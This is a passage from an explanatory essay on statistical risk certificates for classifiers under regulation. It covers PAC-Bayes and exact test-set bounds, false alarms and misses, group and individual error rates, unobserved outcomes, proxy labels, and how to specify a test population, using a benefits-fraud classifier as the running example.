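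The published certificates that use a trained prior also look slightly too low. For these, n should be the number of images left for certification, which is 15,000 for the best CIFAR-10 result. The paper's figures for the empirical risk and the divergence give the published 16.7% only if n is 50,000, the size of the whole training set. With 15,000, the bound is between 17.1% and 17.6%, depending on which n the paper used to scale the divergence. The MNIST certificates with trained priors show the same pattern. The correction is less than one percentage point and does not change the broad result, but it could determine whether a system meets a 17% threshold.

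### The dispute over small datasets

Certifying from training data should help most when data are scarce. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* tested this on four public datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 cases. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues randomly deleted up to 98% of each dataset and compared two strategies. The traditional strategy was to train an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining data and use the other 10% to calculate a test-set bound. The self-certified strategy was to train a randomised network on all the remaining data and calculate a PAC-Bayes bound.

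With most of the data removed, the test-set bounds on the two smallest datasets, Spambase and Bioresponse, rose to between 70% and 80%. The PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that self-certified learning had been achieved for small datasets.

The comparison disadvantaged the test-set bounds more than it appears to. Deleting 98% of the data left 92 cases in Spambase and 75 in Bioresponse, so the held-out tenth contained at most nine cases. At the experiment's confidence level, a classifier that gets all nine right still has an exact error bound of 31%. The test-set bound therefore could not have matched the PAC-Bayes result on Spambase, however good the network was. Holding out half of the 92 cases would have given a bound of 7% for an error-free test, but would have left the network less data to learn from. Pérez-Ortiz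 and colleagues acknowledge that the share held out may affect their conclusions, and report similar results when holding out 20%.

The self-certified strategy had more cases for its certificate. It used 50% to 80% of the data to train the prior and the rest, between 18 and 46 cases for Spambase, to calculate the bound. The final split was the one with the best certificate among several tried, and the paper mentions no correction for this choice. On MNIST the omission would hardly matter, since correcting for even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to K/n. With 46 cases, correcting for four splits would add 0.03 and raise the lowest attainable bound from about 13% to 15%.

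The low Spambase figure is also hard to explain. On 46 cases, a PAC-Bayes bound below 20% allows at most one error, even if the divergence is zero. A test-set bound of 70% to 80% on nine cases corresponds to three or four errors. Yet the paper reports comparable test errors, on average, for the two kinds of network. Using too large a value of n, as in the CIFAR-10 calculation, would produce such a gap, but the published details do not show whether this happened. Someone would need to recalculate the bound before relying on it.

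Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*. They generated simple artificial classification tasks with 30 or 60 cases each. For each type of bound, they used 80,000 such tasks to tune a separate learning algorithm to make that bound as low as possible. They also varied the share of the data used to train the prior (or, for a test-set bound, the classifier) from zero to 80%.

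On new tasks, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than test-set bounds based on the simplified Chernoff formula. The exact binomial test-set bound was tighter than both, and did best with 60% of the cases held out. The paper's theory helps explain why. If training leaves the prior unchanged, the standard PAC-Bayes proof can at best produce the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound. Foong and colleagues therefore think PAC-Bayes needs a new proof technique to compete with the exact bound on small datasets.

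Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in datasets and training methods, with the training method perhaps the most significant. They minimised a PAC-Bayes bound on each dataset, while Foong and colleagues tuned their algorithms to give low bounds on average across many tasks. The share of data held out seems at least as important. Foong and colleagues held out 60% of the cases for the test-set bound, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held out 10% or 20%. Foong and colleagues also omitted the correction for choosing a split, but they say that a strict guarantee would require it and that they varied the split only for illustration. Their experiment is the more convincing one on the narrow question of which method can give the lowest bound.

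It also contains the best argument for PAC-Bayes. When 40% of the data was used for the prior or for training, the classifier with the exact test-set bound had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier. In one task with 30 cases, an authority that compared only the bounds would have chosen the test-set classifier, which had a bound of 20% and a true risk of 8.7%, over the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had a bound of 22% and a true risk of 4.5%.

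### Tighter bounds and larger models since 2025

García-Pérez and colleagues went back to priors that use no data. One of their new formulas is

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + K/n + √( 2 L̂(Q) K/n )

In the agency's example with a divergence of 100, the formula gives 21.7%, between the quadratic bound of 27.1% and the kl bound of 17.8%. It cannot improve on the kl bound for a network that is already trained, but training with it may produce a network that is easier to certify. They also found a way to train on the kl bound directly.

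In their experiments, the MNIST certificates fell to about 32%, essentially the 2021 figure for the same kind of network with random starting weights. The best certificate on CIFAR-10 was 74%, compared with the 90% error rate of guessing among ten categories. They describe this as the first non-vacuous result on CIFAR-10, which is true only if one excludes trained priors. The bounds for larger networks were still vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the divergence growing with the number of weights, and expect little progress without new network designs or bounds that take the design into account.

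*Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) reports much better figures, with certificates typically within three percentage points of the test error, including on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Its method uses a "localized" prior, concentrated near the weights that ordinary training tends to produce, and sets no data aside to train that prior. The theory relies on an approximation for very wide networks. An authority would also need to know how the developer found these weights without using the certifying cases, since the validity of the bound depends on it.

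Other researchers have applied the method to systems that act. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) certifies control policies for simulated walking and similar movements. After training, the policy performs a small number of trial runs. The procedure splits these runs into portions and uses the result from each as the prior for the next. The paper reports that the certificates were tight enough for practical use. However, the trial runs are new evaluation data, so the procedure makes testing more efficient but does not remove the need for it. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) extends the theory to feedback controllers.

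The safety judges studied in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) are among the largest models with certificates. A judge is a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The five judges in the main experiments have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so a bound with a penalty for every weight would be far too loose to be useful. Lamb and colleagues therefore leave the existing model unchanged and train a very small add-on, so that the penalty applies only to the add-on.

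The prior gives a probability of roughly 2^−b to an add-on that takes b bits to describe. If the posterior puts all its probability on a single add-on, the divergence is about b × ln 2. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest add-on has one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale. It takes 80 bits in total, so the divergence is about 55, plus a little for bookkeeping. LoRA, the standard method of adapting such models, needed 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its error bounds were 100% in every experiment.

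With about 300,000 labelled answers, the best certificate was tight, at 16.9% for a judge with a test error of 16.2%. With 792 answers, the certificates left much more uncertainty, at between 36% and 40% for test errors between 14% and 20%. Both results cover the single judge that would be used, with no random weights. Unlike the 2021 comparison, the calculation also accounts for the choice among configurations, which would add only 10 bits for a thousand configurations.

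Lamb and colleagues also compared these certificates with held-out bounds. On the two smallest datasets, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter by up to 27 percentage points when the held-out share was small. The held-out bound became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out, or 79 cases in the smallest dataset. On the second-largest dataset, holding out 1% was enough. The comparison used the Chernoff formula for the held-out bound, so the exact binomial bound would have been somewhat tighter.

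### Using the bounds for oversight

Most PAC-Bayes certificates apply to a randomised predictor, which draws new weights for each prediction. If the benefits agency used one, it could flag a claim on Monday and clear an identical claim on Tuesday because the weights had changed. The agency could avoid this by drawing the weights once and keeping them, or by using the centre of the posterior. The bound covers neither of these fixed classifiers, even though they may well be more accurate. In one of the MNIST experiments with random starting weights, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured a test error of 5.6% for the centre and 9.2% for the randomised predictor.

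For a yes-or-no decision, the risk of a majority vote over all possible draws is at most twice that of the randomised predictor, because at least half of the draws are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. This guarantee is weak, since it would raise the agency's bound from 7.3% to 14.6%. Bounds for a single fixed model, such as those for the safety judges, avoid this doubling. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to provide such bounds for networks left as they were trained.

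The method also requires more computation. A randomised network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, training on a bound takes longer, and computing the certificate may require sampling thousands of networks. This is manageable for small networks. García-Pérez and colleagues needed a few minutes per run on one graphics card.

The loss of accuracy is a greater concern for a regulator, because the lowest certificate often belongs to a less accurate classifier. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gave the divergence less weight in training, the test error of one MNIST network fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, while its certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. On the 792 labelled answers, Lamb and colleagues got a test error of 20.4% and a bound of 39.4% when they chose one judge's add-on by its certificate. When they chose it by its error on held-out answers, the test error was 16.8% and the bound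 was 56.8%. In both cases, a rule that rewards low PAC-Bayes certificates would push providers towards the less accurate classifier.

Finally, an outsider has to trust that the prior never saw the certifying data. Suppose a provider trains a network until it has memorised all 1,000 claims, declares the result to be its prior and makes no further changes. The empirical risk and the divergence are both zero, and the formula gives a bound of 0.7%, whatever the true error rate. An outsider could not detect the mistake from the finished network or the arithmetic. A provider can also make this mistake unintentionally, especially when it builds on someone else's model. The certificates for safety judges are valid only if the underlying models did not learn from the certifying answers, which come from public benchmarks. Lamb and colleagues write only that they are "not aware" of these benchmarks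 being in the training data.

An authority that can obtain a few hundred fresh labelled cases should therefore prefer a held-out test. The exact bound is simpler, applies to the classifier actually in use, and holds no matter how the provider trained it. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful to providers who want to compare models without giving up training data, and in fields where labels are so rare that withholding even a small test set from training would harm the classifier. In such a field, the authority could require the provider to deposit its prior before releasing the certifying cases.

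## Choosing which errors the bound covers

If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a system that never flags a claim is wrong about 2% of them. On 1,000 random claims it would make about 20 errors, which gives an exact bound of 2.9%. The agency's classifier made 30 errors and has a bound of 4.1%. Both bounds are valid and reasonably tight, but an authority that compared only the bounds would choose the system that misses every fraudulent claim.

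### False alarms and misses

The comparison goes wrong because the loss does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A false alarm puts an honest claimant under investigation, while a miss lets a fraudulent claim through. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, and the classifier missed 10 of them and flagged 20 honest claims. The same test then supports four different bounds, each at 95% confidence.

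| Error measure | Errors | Out of | Observed rate | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 30 | 1,000 claims | 3% | 4.1% |
| False alarms | 20 | 980 honest claims | 2% | 3% |
| Misses | 10 | 20 fraudulent claims | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 30 flagged claims | 67% | 81% |

A limit on misses would rule out the system that never flags anyone, since it misses every fraud. But the bound on misses is loose, because a random sample contains few frauds. To support a limit of 5%, the classifier would have to catch at least 59 frauds without a miss, and the agency would need about 2,950 randomly sampled claims to find that many.

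The last row depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. If fraud fell from 2% to 0.5% of claims while the classifier's miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 33% to 11%, but the overall error rate would also fall, from 3% to 2.3%. The agency could therefore report a better certificate while a larger share of the people it investigates are innocent.

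*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates this effect for COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, its high-risk label for violence was 4.3 times as common among people who later reoffended violently as among those who did not. Because 17.3% of people in the data reoffended violently, 47% of the high-risk labels were correct. At a base rate of 2%, which is more typical of violent felonies before trial, only 8% would be correct, and a court would detain 12.5 people for each offence it prevented. Air passenger screening has even lower base rates. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the EU's Court of Justice for ruling on such a system without addressing this problem, and calls for the rate of false alarms to be made public.

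The two mistakes also do different amounts of harm. In the melanoma example of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary examination, while a miss can leave a cancer untreated. The app's 99.8% comes from a news headline that describes the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", but a program that clears every mole could score about as well on that narrower measure too.

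One remedy is to give each type of mistake its own weight in the loss. The agency's classifier makes 10 misses and 20 false alarms, while flagging nobody would produce 20 misses. The classifier therefore does less harm than no classifier only if missing a fraud is more than twice as bad as investigating an honest person. Statistics can't determine the ratio between the two harms, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a ratio exists is a value judgement, since some people reject any exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service. Separate limits on misses and false alarms avoid a single exchange rate, but someone still has to decide how much of each mistake to tolerate. Separate limits are also easier for an outsider to interpret, and they let the agency keep the exact binomial bound, which does not cover weighted losses.

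### Groups

An average over all claimants can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims came from members of a minority, and the classifier got 6 of those wrong and 24 of the other 900. The exact bound is 11.5% for the minority and about 3.7% for everyone else. The overall bound of 4.1% is correct, but it mostly reflects the error rate for the majority.

The minority's bound is higher partly because its observed error rate is higher and partly because its sample is small. With 500 minority claims and the same 6% error rate, the bound would be about 8%. Splitting the errors by type leaves even less data for each bound. If 2 of the 100 minority claims were fraudulent and the classifier caught both, the bound on its miss rate for the group would still be 78%.

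If an authority wants the bounds for several groups to hold at once, the Bonferroni correction raises the minority's bound from 11.5% to 12.6% for two groups and to about 17% for 58. The number of groups grows quickly when they combine characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can match the population on each characteristic separately and still poorly represent a combination, such as Black women.

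Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a less conservative correction for overlapping groups. Their bootstrap method draws many new samples with replacement from the test data and records the largest deviation of any group's error rate from its original value in each sample. These deviations determine how much margin the bounds need. Because the error rates of overlapping groups tend to deviate together, the margin can be smaller than one that treats every group as a separate test.

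When groups differ in size, a single margin wide enough for the smallest is too wide for the rest. Cherian and Candès's first attempt to adjust for size gave vacuous bounds for all but the largest groups. Their final version scales the margin with group size roughly as an ordinary error bar would, down to a minimum size that the auditor chooses. This gives usable bounds for many more groups but slightly looser ones for the largest. The confidence level is only approximate and becomes accurate as the sample grows, whereas the exact bound with δ divided equally holds at any sample size.

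Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups. They looked for groups whose false alarm rate was more than five percentage points above the average, and allowed an expected 10% of their warnings to be wrong. They accept this looser standard because a false warning does less damage than a false assurance that a group is treated well. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers another method for certifying groups and issuing warnings about them.

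For many small groups, the test data won't show whether the classifier meets the limit. For the agency's minority group, a lower bound calculated in the same way as the upper one is about 2.6%. If the limit is 5%, the data can't establish either compliance or a violation, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A provider benefits from having few minority cases in its test if the authority must prove a violation, but has a reason to collect more if it must prove compliance itself. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds this incentive to collect more data into its proposed fairness measures and reports experiments in which they reward additional data. Requiring the provider to prove compliance suits certificates better, although for very small groups a provider may never find enough cases.

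### Individuals

A claimant may want to know the chance that the classifier is wrong about their particular claim, not just the average for a group. If nearly every claim is unique in its details, no amount of data is enough to determine that chance without further assumptions. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that without such assumptions, confidence intervals for these individual probabilities can't become narrow, however large the sample.

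The agency sees each claim only once, so its data would look the same in two different cases. In the first, every claim has a 3% chance of a wrong decision. In the second, the classifier is certain to get 3% of claims wrong and the rest right, with the bad claims scattered at random. An interval for a single claim's chance of error that is valid without assumptions has to be valid in both cases, so it can't be a narrow range around 3%.

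Barber's formula gives the minimum average width of the intervals. If every claim had a 3% chance of error, a 95% confidence upper limit on an individual claim's chance of error would have to average at least 30%. For events with a 50% chance, the interval would have to cover at least 95 percentage points on average. These minimums apply even if the 95% only has to hold on average over new cases, not for each one.

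Assuming that similar claims have similar error probabilities can narrow the intervals, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that finite data can't confirm this assumption. Describing people more coarsely also helps. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), useful intervals become possible when the number of distinct descriptions is well below the square of the sample size. For 1,000 claims, the square is a million. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 descriptions, but thirty produce more than a billion. With a coarse description, however, the "individual" probability is the average for everyone who shares that description.

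Each person also belongs to many such groups. A claimant may be self-employed, over 60 and new to the district, and the classifier's error rate may differ among these groups. Philosophers call the choice among the groups the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys several accounts of what an individual's risk could mean and finds them all inadequate, but notes that one can still test a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes over many cases.

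A more general objection to certificates is that they describe averages, while officials judge individuals. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that nobody should presume a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate overall. The greater the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception. They compare this with the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision against mandatory death sentences, which required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

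Human officials also rely on averages, as Cen and Raghavan acknowledge, but different officials make different mistakes, while a widely used program can repeat the same mistake about the same person. A certificate for a 3% error rate would be identical whether every claimant occasionally gets a wrong decision or the same 3% of claimants get one every year.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) give a partial answer in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Suppose the agency and a claimants' organisation have models that disagree about many people. They can collect the people whom one model scores much higher than the other and measure how often fraud occurs among them. At least one model's average for this group must be wrong, so its owner corrects it, and they repeat the comparison. Each correction makes a model more accurate, which limits the number of rounds, and the process ends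 with models that agree about almost everyone.

A guarantee that the models agree about most people offers little to a person on whom they still disagree. Roth and colleagues respond that there are few such people, so an authority can send their cases to experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is a good answer for disputed cases, but two models can also agree about someone and both be wrong, and the guarantee does not limit how often that happens.

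The better reply is that approving a system and deciding a case require different evidence. An authority choosing between systems affects thousands of people, so it can reasonably consider the average error rate. An official deciding whether to stop one person's benefits needs evidence about that person. The objection therefore rules out using a 4.1% certificate to justify a penalty, but not using it to decide whether the classifier may select claims for human investigation. Cen and Raghavan likewise do not conclude that data-driven rules should be abandoned.

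### Meeting a limit by declining or merging

A provider can lower its certified error rate without improving its model, either by passing hard cases to people or by changing what counts as correct. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, treats both methods together and defines a system's "decision contract" as the set of cases on which the system acts, together with the rule for what counts as a correct answer.

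Suppose a new version of the agency's classifier sorts claims into honest, mistaken and fraudulent, and would get 30 of 1,000 wrong if it decided them all. It passes 200 doubtful claims to staff, including 18 of those it would have got wrong. Of the other 12 errors, 5 confuse an honest mistake with fraud. If the agency then reports only whether a claim was "regular" or "irregular", these 5 count as correct and 7 errors remain. The error rate over all claims has fallen from 3% to 0.7%, although the model is the same. Li proves that the sum always works out this way:

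model's own errors = reported errors + errors on declined cases + errors hidden by merging

Merging is the more misleading method for the people affected, since someone wrongly accused of fraud would probably not consider the decision correct just because their claim was irregular. A low error rate for merged categories does not limit the error rate for the original ones. A system could confuse fraud and mistakes on every irregular claim and still have a merged error rate of zero on those claims.

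A system's ability to decline cases matters most when the error rate is a share of all cases, including those it declined. Li tested language models that name the type of attack behind a security alert or leave the alert to an analyst. On one dataset, one model mislabelled 3.6% of all alerts, which met the 5% limit. But it labelled only 6.3% correctly and declined the rest, so more than a third of the labels it gave were wrong.

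Requiring a minimum coverage closes this loophole. If at most 5% of all cases receive a wrong automated decision and the system decides at least 80% of cases, then at most 5/80, or 6.25%, of its decisions are wrong, and at least 75% of all cases receive a correct decision. Coverage is also easy to certify, because counting the cases a system declines doesn't require knowing the right answers. With a minimum coverage of 50%, 16 of Li's 18 combinations of model and dataset passed.

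Li shows mathematically that both loopholes are possible, but the evidence that they are common is weaker. An earlier analysis found a system that met its limit by declining every alert, but Li withdrew this as a lasting example after 20 retrained versions all behaved normally. In the test of merged categories, merging hid about one error among 47,425 alerts. However, a provider under pressure to meet a limit has more reason to use these loopholes than a researcher does.

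Some authorities will limit errors among the decided cases instead. A system can then no longer satisfy the limit simply by acting rarely, but it may still have to decline a great deal. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for language models that extract data or answer questions. Let L be the model's own error rate, τ the limit and c the coverage. At most τ × c of all cases can be wrong decisions, and at worst the model would have been wrong on every declined case, so L ≤ τc + (1 − c). Rearranged, this becomes

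share declined ≥ (L − τ) / (1 − τ)

A model with a 24% error rate must decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit on errors among the cases it answers. On one set of questions, the models in Kotte's experiments erred 80.4% of the time on average, so they would have to decline at least 78.2% of the questions to meet the same limit. More test data or a tighter bound can't lower these minimums.

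The minimum assumes that the model's confidence scores perfectly separate its wrong answers from its right ones. If the scores carry no information, the answers it keeps are wrong as often as those it declines, and it can meet the limit only by declining everything. Real models fall in between. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%, and the most successful of three bounds certified only 80 of them. An authority can save itself and the provider some effort by measuring the model's overall error rate before asking for a certificate with a limit far below it.

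The declined cases still need a decision, and the people in them are not a random sample. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that declining uncertain cases can widen the gap in error rates between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models may decline more often for women and people from racialised communities, whom training data often represents poorly. Whether that helps or harms them depends on the person who decides their cases instead. A bound on the automated decisions doesn't cover that person's errors, so an authority concerned with errors across the whole service also needs to test its staff's decisions.

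### Outcomes that nobody observes

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing the right answers. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approved 60% of applicants, and a new model misjudges 5% of those, or 3% of all applicants. The model might be right about every refused applicant or wrong about every one, so its risk could be anywhere between 3% and 43%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

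The usual solution is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded details. This assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something the records don't contain, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem for judges and derives only ranges when such hidden knowledge affects decisions. To get a single number, it has to assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same records.

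*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) replaces that assumption with an explicit limit, Γ, on the factor by which the odds of an outcome may differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded details. If half of the approved applicants of some type defaulted and Γ is 2, the default rate among similar refused applicants may lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. If Γ is 1, the two groups have the same default rate. The method certifies a range that contains every level of risk compatible with the data and with Γ. Risk here means the average loss among the worst cases, such as the 5% of applicants for whom the model's forecasts were furthest off, rather than the average error rate.

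More data narrows this range but can't reduce it to a single value. In Mansouri's simulations, with losses between 0 and 1, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the width of the certified range from 0.61 to 0.15. A width of about 0.095 would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, because it comes from the hidden outcomes rather than chance.

Mansouri also examined 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. On these loans alone, one of three models had the lowest loss in the worst 5% of cases, but in estimates for all applicants it had the highest, even with Γ = 1. These estimates are uncertain because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below LendingClub's minimum, and there were no loan outcomes for anyone in that group.

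In a second experiment, Mansouri took loans with recorded outcomes and hid about 55% of them in a way that corresponds to Γ = 3, so the correct rankings were known. When the method assumed Γ = 1, it ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct Γ and a focus on the worst 5% of cases, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. In practice, the lender doesn't know the correct Γ. Because the certificate depends on Γ as much as on the sample, it should include the assumed value and the reasons for choosing it.

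Revealing some of the hidden outcomes works better than collecting more of the visible ones. In Mansouri's experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the ambiguity for a fixed model and loss cut-off when the method chose the most informative cases, but 16% of the ambiguity when it chose cases at random. The benefits agency can easily reveal hidden outcomes by investigating claims that the classifier cleared, as it did for its certificate. If it investigated only flagged claims, it would never see a miss. A lender has to grant some of the loans it would normally refuse to learn whether those applicants would repay.

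### Labels that stand in for the truth

Sometimes a certificate compares decisions with an answer that is available for every case but is not the one that matters. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) studied language models that accept or reject statements extracted from patients' records. To save memory, they compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely. Their certificate limits how often a compressed model's decision differs from the original's. When the compressed model is not confident enough, the original decides instead.

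The certificate therefore bounds how often the compressed model disagrees with the original, not how often it makes medical errors. Lazem and Teahan say that a decision that was wrong in the original remains wrong after compression. The compressed model can err only where the original errs or where the two disagree, so if they disagree on at most 5% of cases and the original errs on 10%, the compressed model errs on at most 15%. Without a figure for the original's errors, the 5% bound does not limit medical errors.

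The average also hid a high rate of disagreement on one model's rejections. With a 5% limit, observed disagreement on decisions left to the compressed model was at most 3.9% for each of the 11 models, but Lazem and Teahan found a rate of 17.4% among the statements this one model had rejected. They corrected this by certifying acceptances and rejections separately. Three models could not be certified for rejections, two of them because there were too few to test, so the original model had to take over all of those decisions.

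Predictions about crime have a similar problem, because courts record arrests, not offences. Suppose that 20% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly would have an error rate of zero on the recorded data. But it would rate the first group as twice as dangerous as the second, and miss three quarters of the reoffenders in the second. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest.

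The difference extends beyond minor offences, where the police have most discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of an arrest for a violent crime also varies with characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Testing a tool against arrests can make it appear fairer than it is. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) explains that people with the same arrest record may have committed different numbers of crimes if the police arrest one group more readily. It uses national surveys to estimate the number of crimes per arrest, so others can examine its estimates and it doesn't have to rely on the doubtful assumption that arrests reflect crimes equally well for every group.

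*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a program used in medicine that appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when evaluators used the cost of care as the outcome. Cost was a poor substitute for need because Black patients faced barriers to care and cost less to treat than equally ill white patients. The paper recommends checking whether a result holds for several substitute outcomes, and how it changes under different assumptions about how they relate to the real outcome.

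The agency's certificate also relies on a substitute, because it counts a claim as fraudulent if an investigator concluded that it was. If investigators are wrong about at most 1% of all claims, the bound on the classifier's real error rate rises from 4.1% to 5.1%. To justify the 1%, the agency could have a second team reinvestigate a random sample of claims without seeing the first team's findings, although this would not reveal mistakes that both teams make.

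## Defining the population and drawing the sample

Even if every label is right, the agency's 4.1% applies only to the claims it sampled from, those filed between January and June 2026. The same classifier could have a different error rate on a different mix of claims.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of about 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets about 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random pictures of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. Each tester could calculate a correct bound, but it would apply to a mix of animals that no customer has.

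A tester who knows the real mix of cases can correct for a sample that doesn't match it. Suppose 90% of claims arrive online and 10% on paper. The agency tests 500 of each and finds 10 errors among the online claims and 60 among the paper ones. The raw error rate is 7%, but weighting the two rates by their real shares gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Applying the same weights to the exact 97.5% upper bounds for the two groups, 3.65% and 15.2%, gives a 95% upper bound of 4.8% on the error rate over all claims. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims with a 3% error rate would give a tighter overall bound, 4.05%, but would contain only about 100 paper claims.

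If the agency had drawn a simple random sample, 70 errors would have meant an error rate of 7%, so nobody can interpret the count without knowing how the agency chose the claims. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) makes the same point with a program that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a random sample, the program could reach 80% accuracy while getting every red part wrong.

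### Functional trustworthiness

Nessler and colleagues base their proposal for the EU on the fact that a test result depends on the population. They call a system functionally trustworthy if its provider can document three things.

1. **An application domain.** Nobody can write down the probability of every possible claim or X-ray, so the provider describes in words how someone could collect one random case at a time. Informed outsiders should reach the same understanding of the description. For an X-ray system, it would include the specification of the machine and the instructions for positioning patients.
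2. **Minimum performance requirements.** These come from a risk analysis. In conventional engineering, the analyst takes the probability of a failure as given. For a trained model, the analyst decides how often each harmful error may occur, and the developers have to meet that figure.
3. **A valid test.** Someone draws independent random cases from the application domain after training has ended, and checks the model against the requirements.

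Nessler and colleagues compare an untested model to a vegetable knife that works on ripe watermelons but squashes crooked cucumbers. The intended purpose "cutting vegetables" does not determine a failure rate. One can measure the probability that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, and the result would probably be different in a commercial kitchen.

For the agency, the second element might require the classifier to flag at most 4% of honest claims and miss at most 60% of fraudulent ones. If the bounds were 3% on false alarms and 70% on misses, the classifier would meet the first requirement but fail the second, even though it missed only half of the frauds in the sample.

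The first element is the hardest to get right. Schweighofer and colleagues concede that even careful readers will interpret a written description slightly differently. They borrow a standard from product liability law, the understanding of an "average informed user". This leaves room for disputes, such as whether a corrected and resubmitted claim counts as new. An authority could look for such ambiguities by asking two outsiders to each draw a sample from the same description and comparing the samples.

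Some systems, such as automatic trains, have no register of cases to draw from. Wiesbrock therefore divides the situations a train might meet into classes by type of track, signals, weather and so on, gives each class a probability, and draws test cases in proportion. The resulting bound applies to this model of the railway, and to the real one only as far as the probabilities are right. Small mistakes may not matter much. If the tester in the earlier example misjudged the share of dogs by five percentage points, the estimated accuracy would be off by only half a point. A mistake about the probability of a rare situation in which the system nearly always fails would distort the estimate more.

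The population of inputs is even harder to define for general-purpose chatbots, because users can type anything. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes the permitted inputs as often difficult to specify, even for a language model that only has to follow a series of coin flips, where a text with too many flips falls outside the domain. Nessler and colleagues think a provider can still test answers to typical first prompts. But an error rate on random prompts does not predict whether users who keep rephrasing a request will eventually get the output they want.

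### A sampling procedure for the fraud classifier

Schweighofer and colleagues split the domain description into the context of use, the technical requirements for inputs, and the sampling method. The agency's version could begin with those three parts and add rules for the test.

1. *Context.* The population is every claim filed with the agency from 1 January to 30 June 2026, online or on paper, in any district. First applications, renewals and resubmissions each count as one claim.
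2. *Inputs.* The classifier uses the form as it stood at the end of the day of filing. Paper forms go through the agency's usual scanners. Nothing that staff add later may enter the calculation.
3. *Sampling.* After the developers have deposited version 4 and its flagging cut-off, a program numbers all the claims in the register and picks 1,000 at random, each with the same chance.
4. *Labels.* Investigators establish the true status of each claim without knowing what the classifier decided.
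5. *Gaps.* A claim that the investigators cannot resolve stays in the sample and counts as an error.

The fourth rule matters because investigators who know that the classifier flagged a claim may look harder and find more fraud. The fifth prevents the agency from dropping difficult claims. With 30 known errors and 20 unresolved claims, the bound would be 6.3% if the unresolved claims were counted as errors and 4.1% if they were left out.

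### Fixed test sets and repeated use

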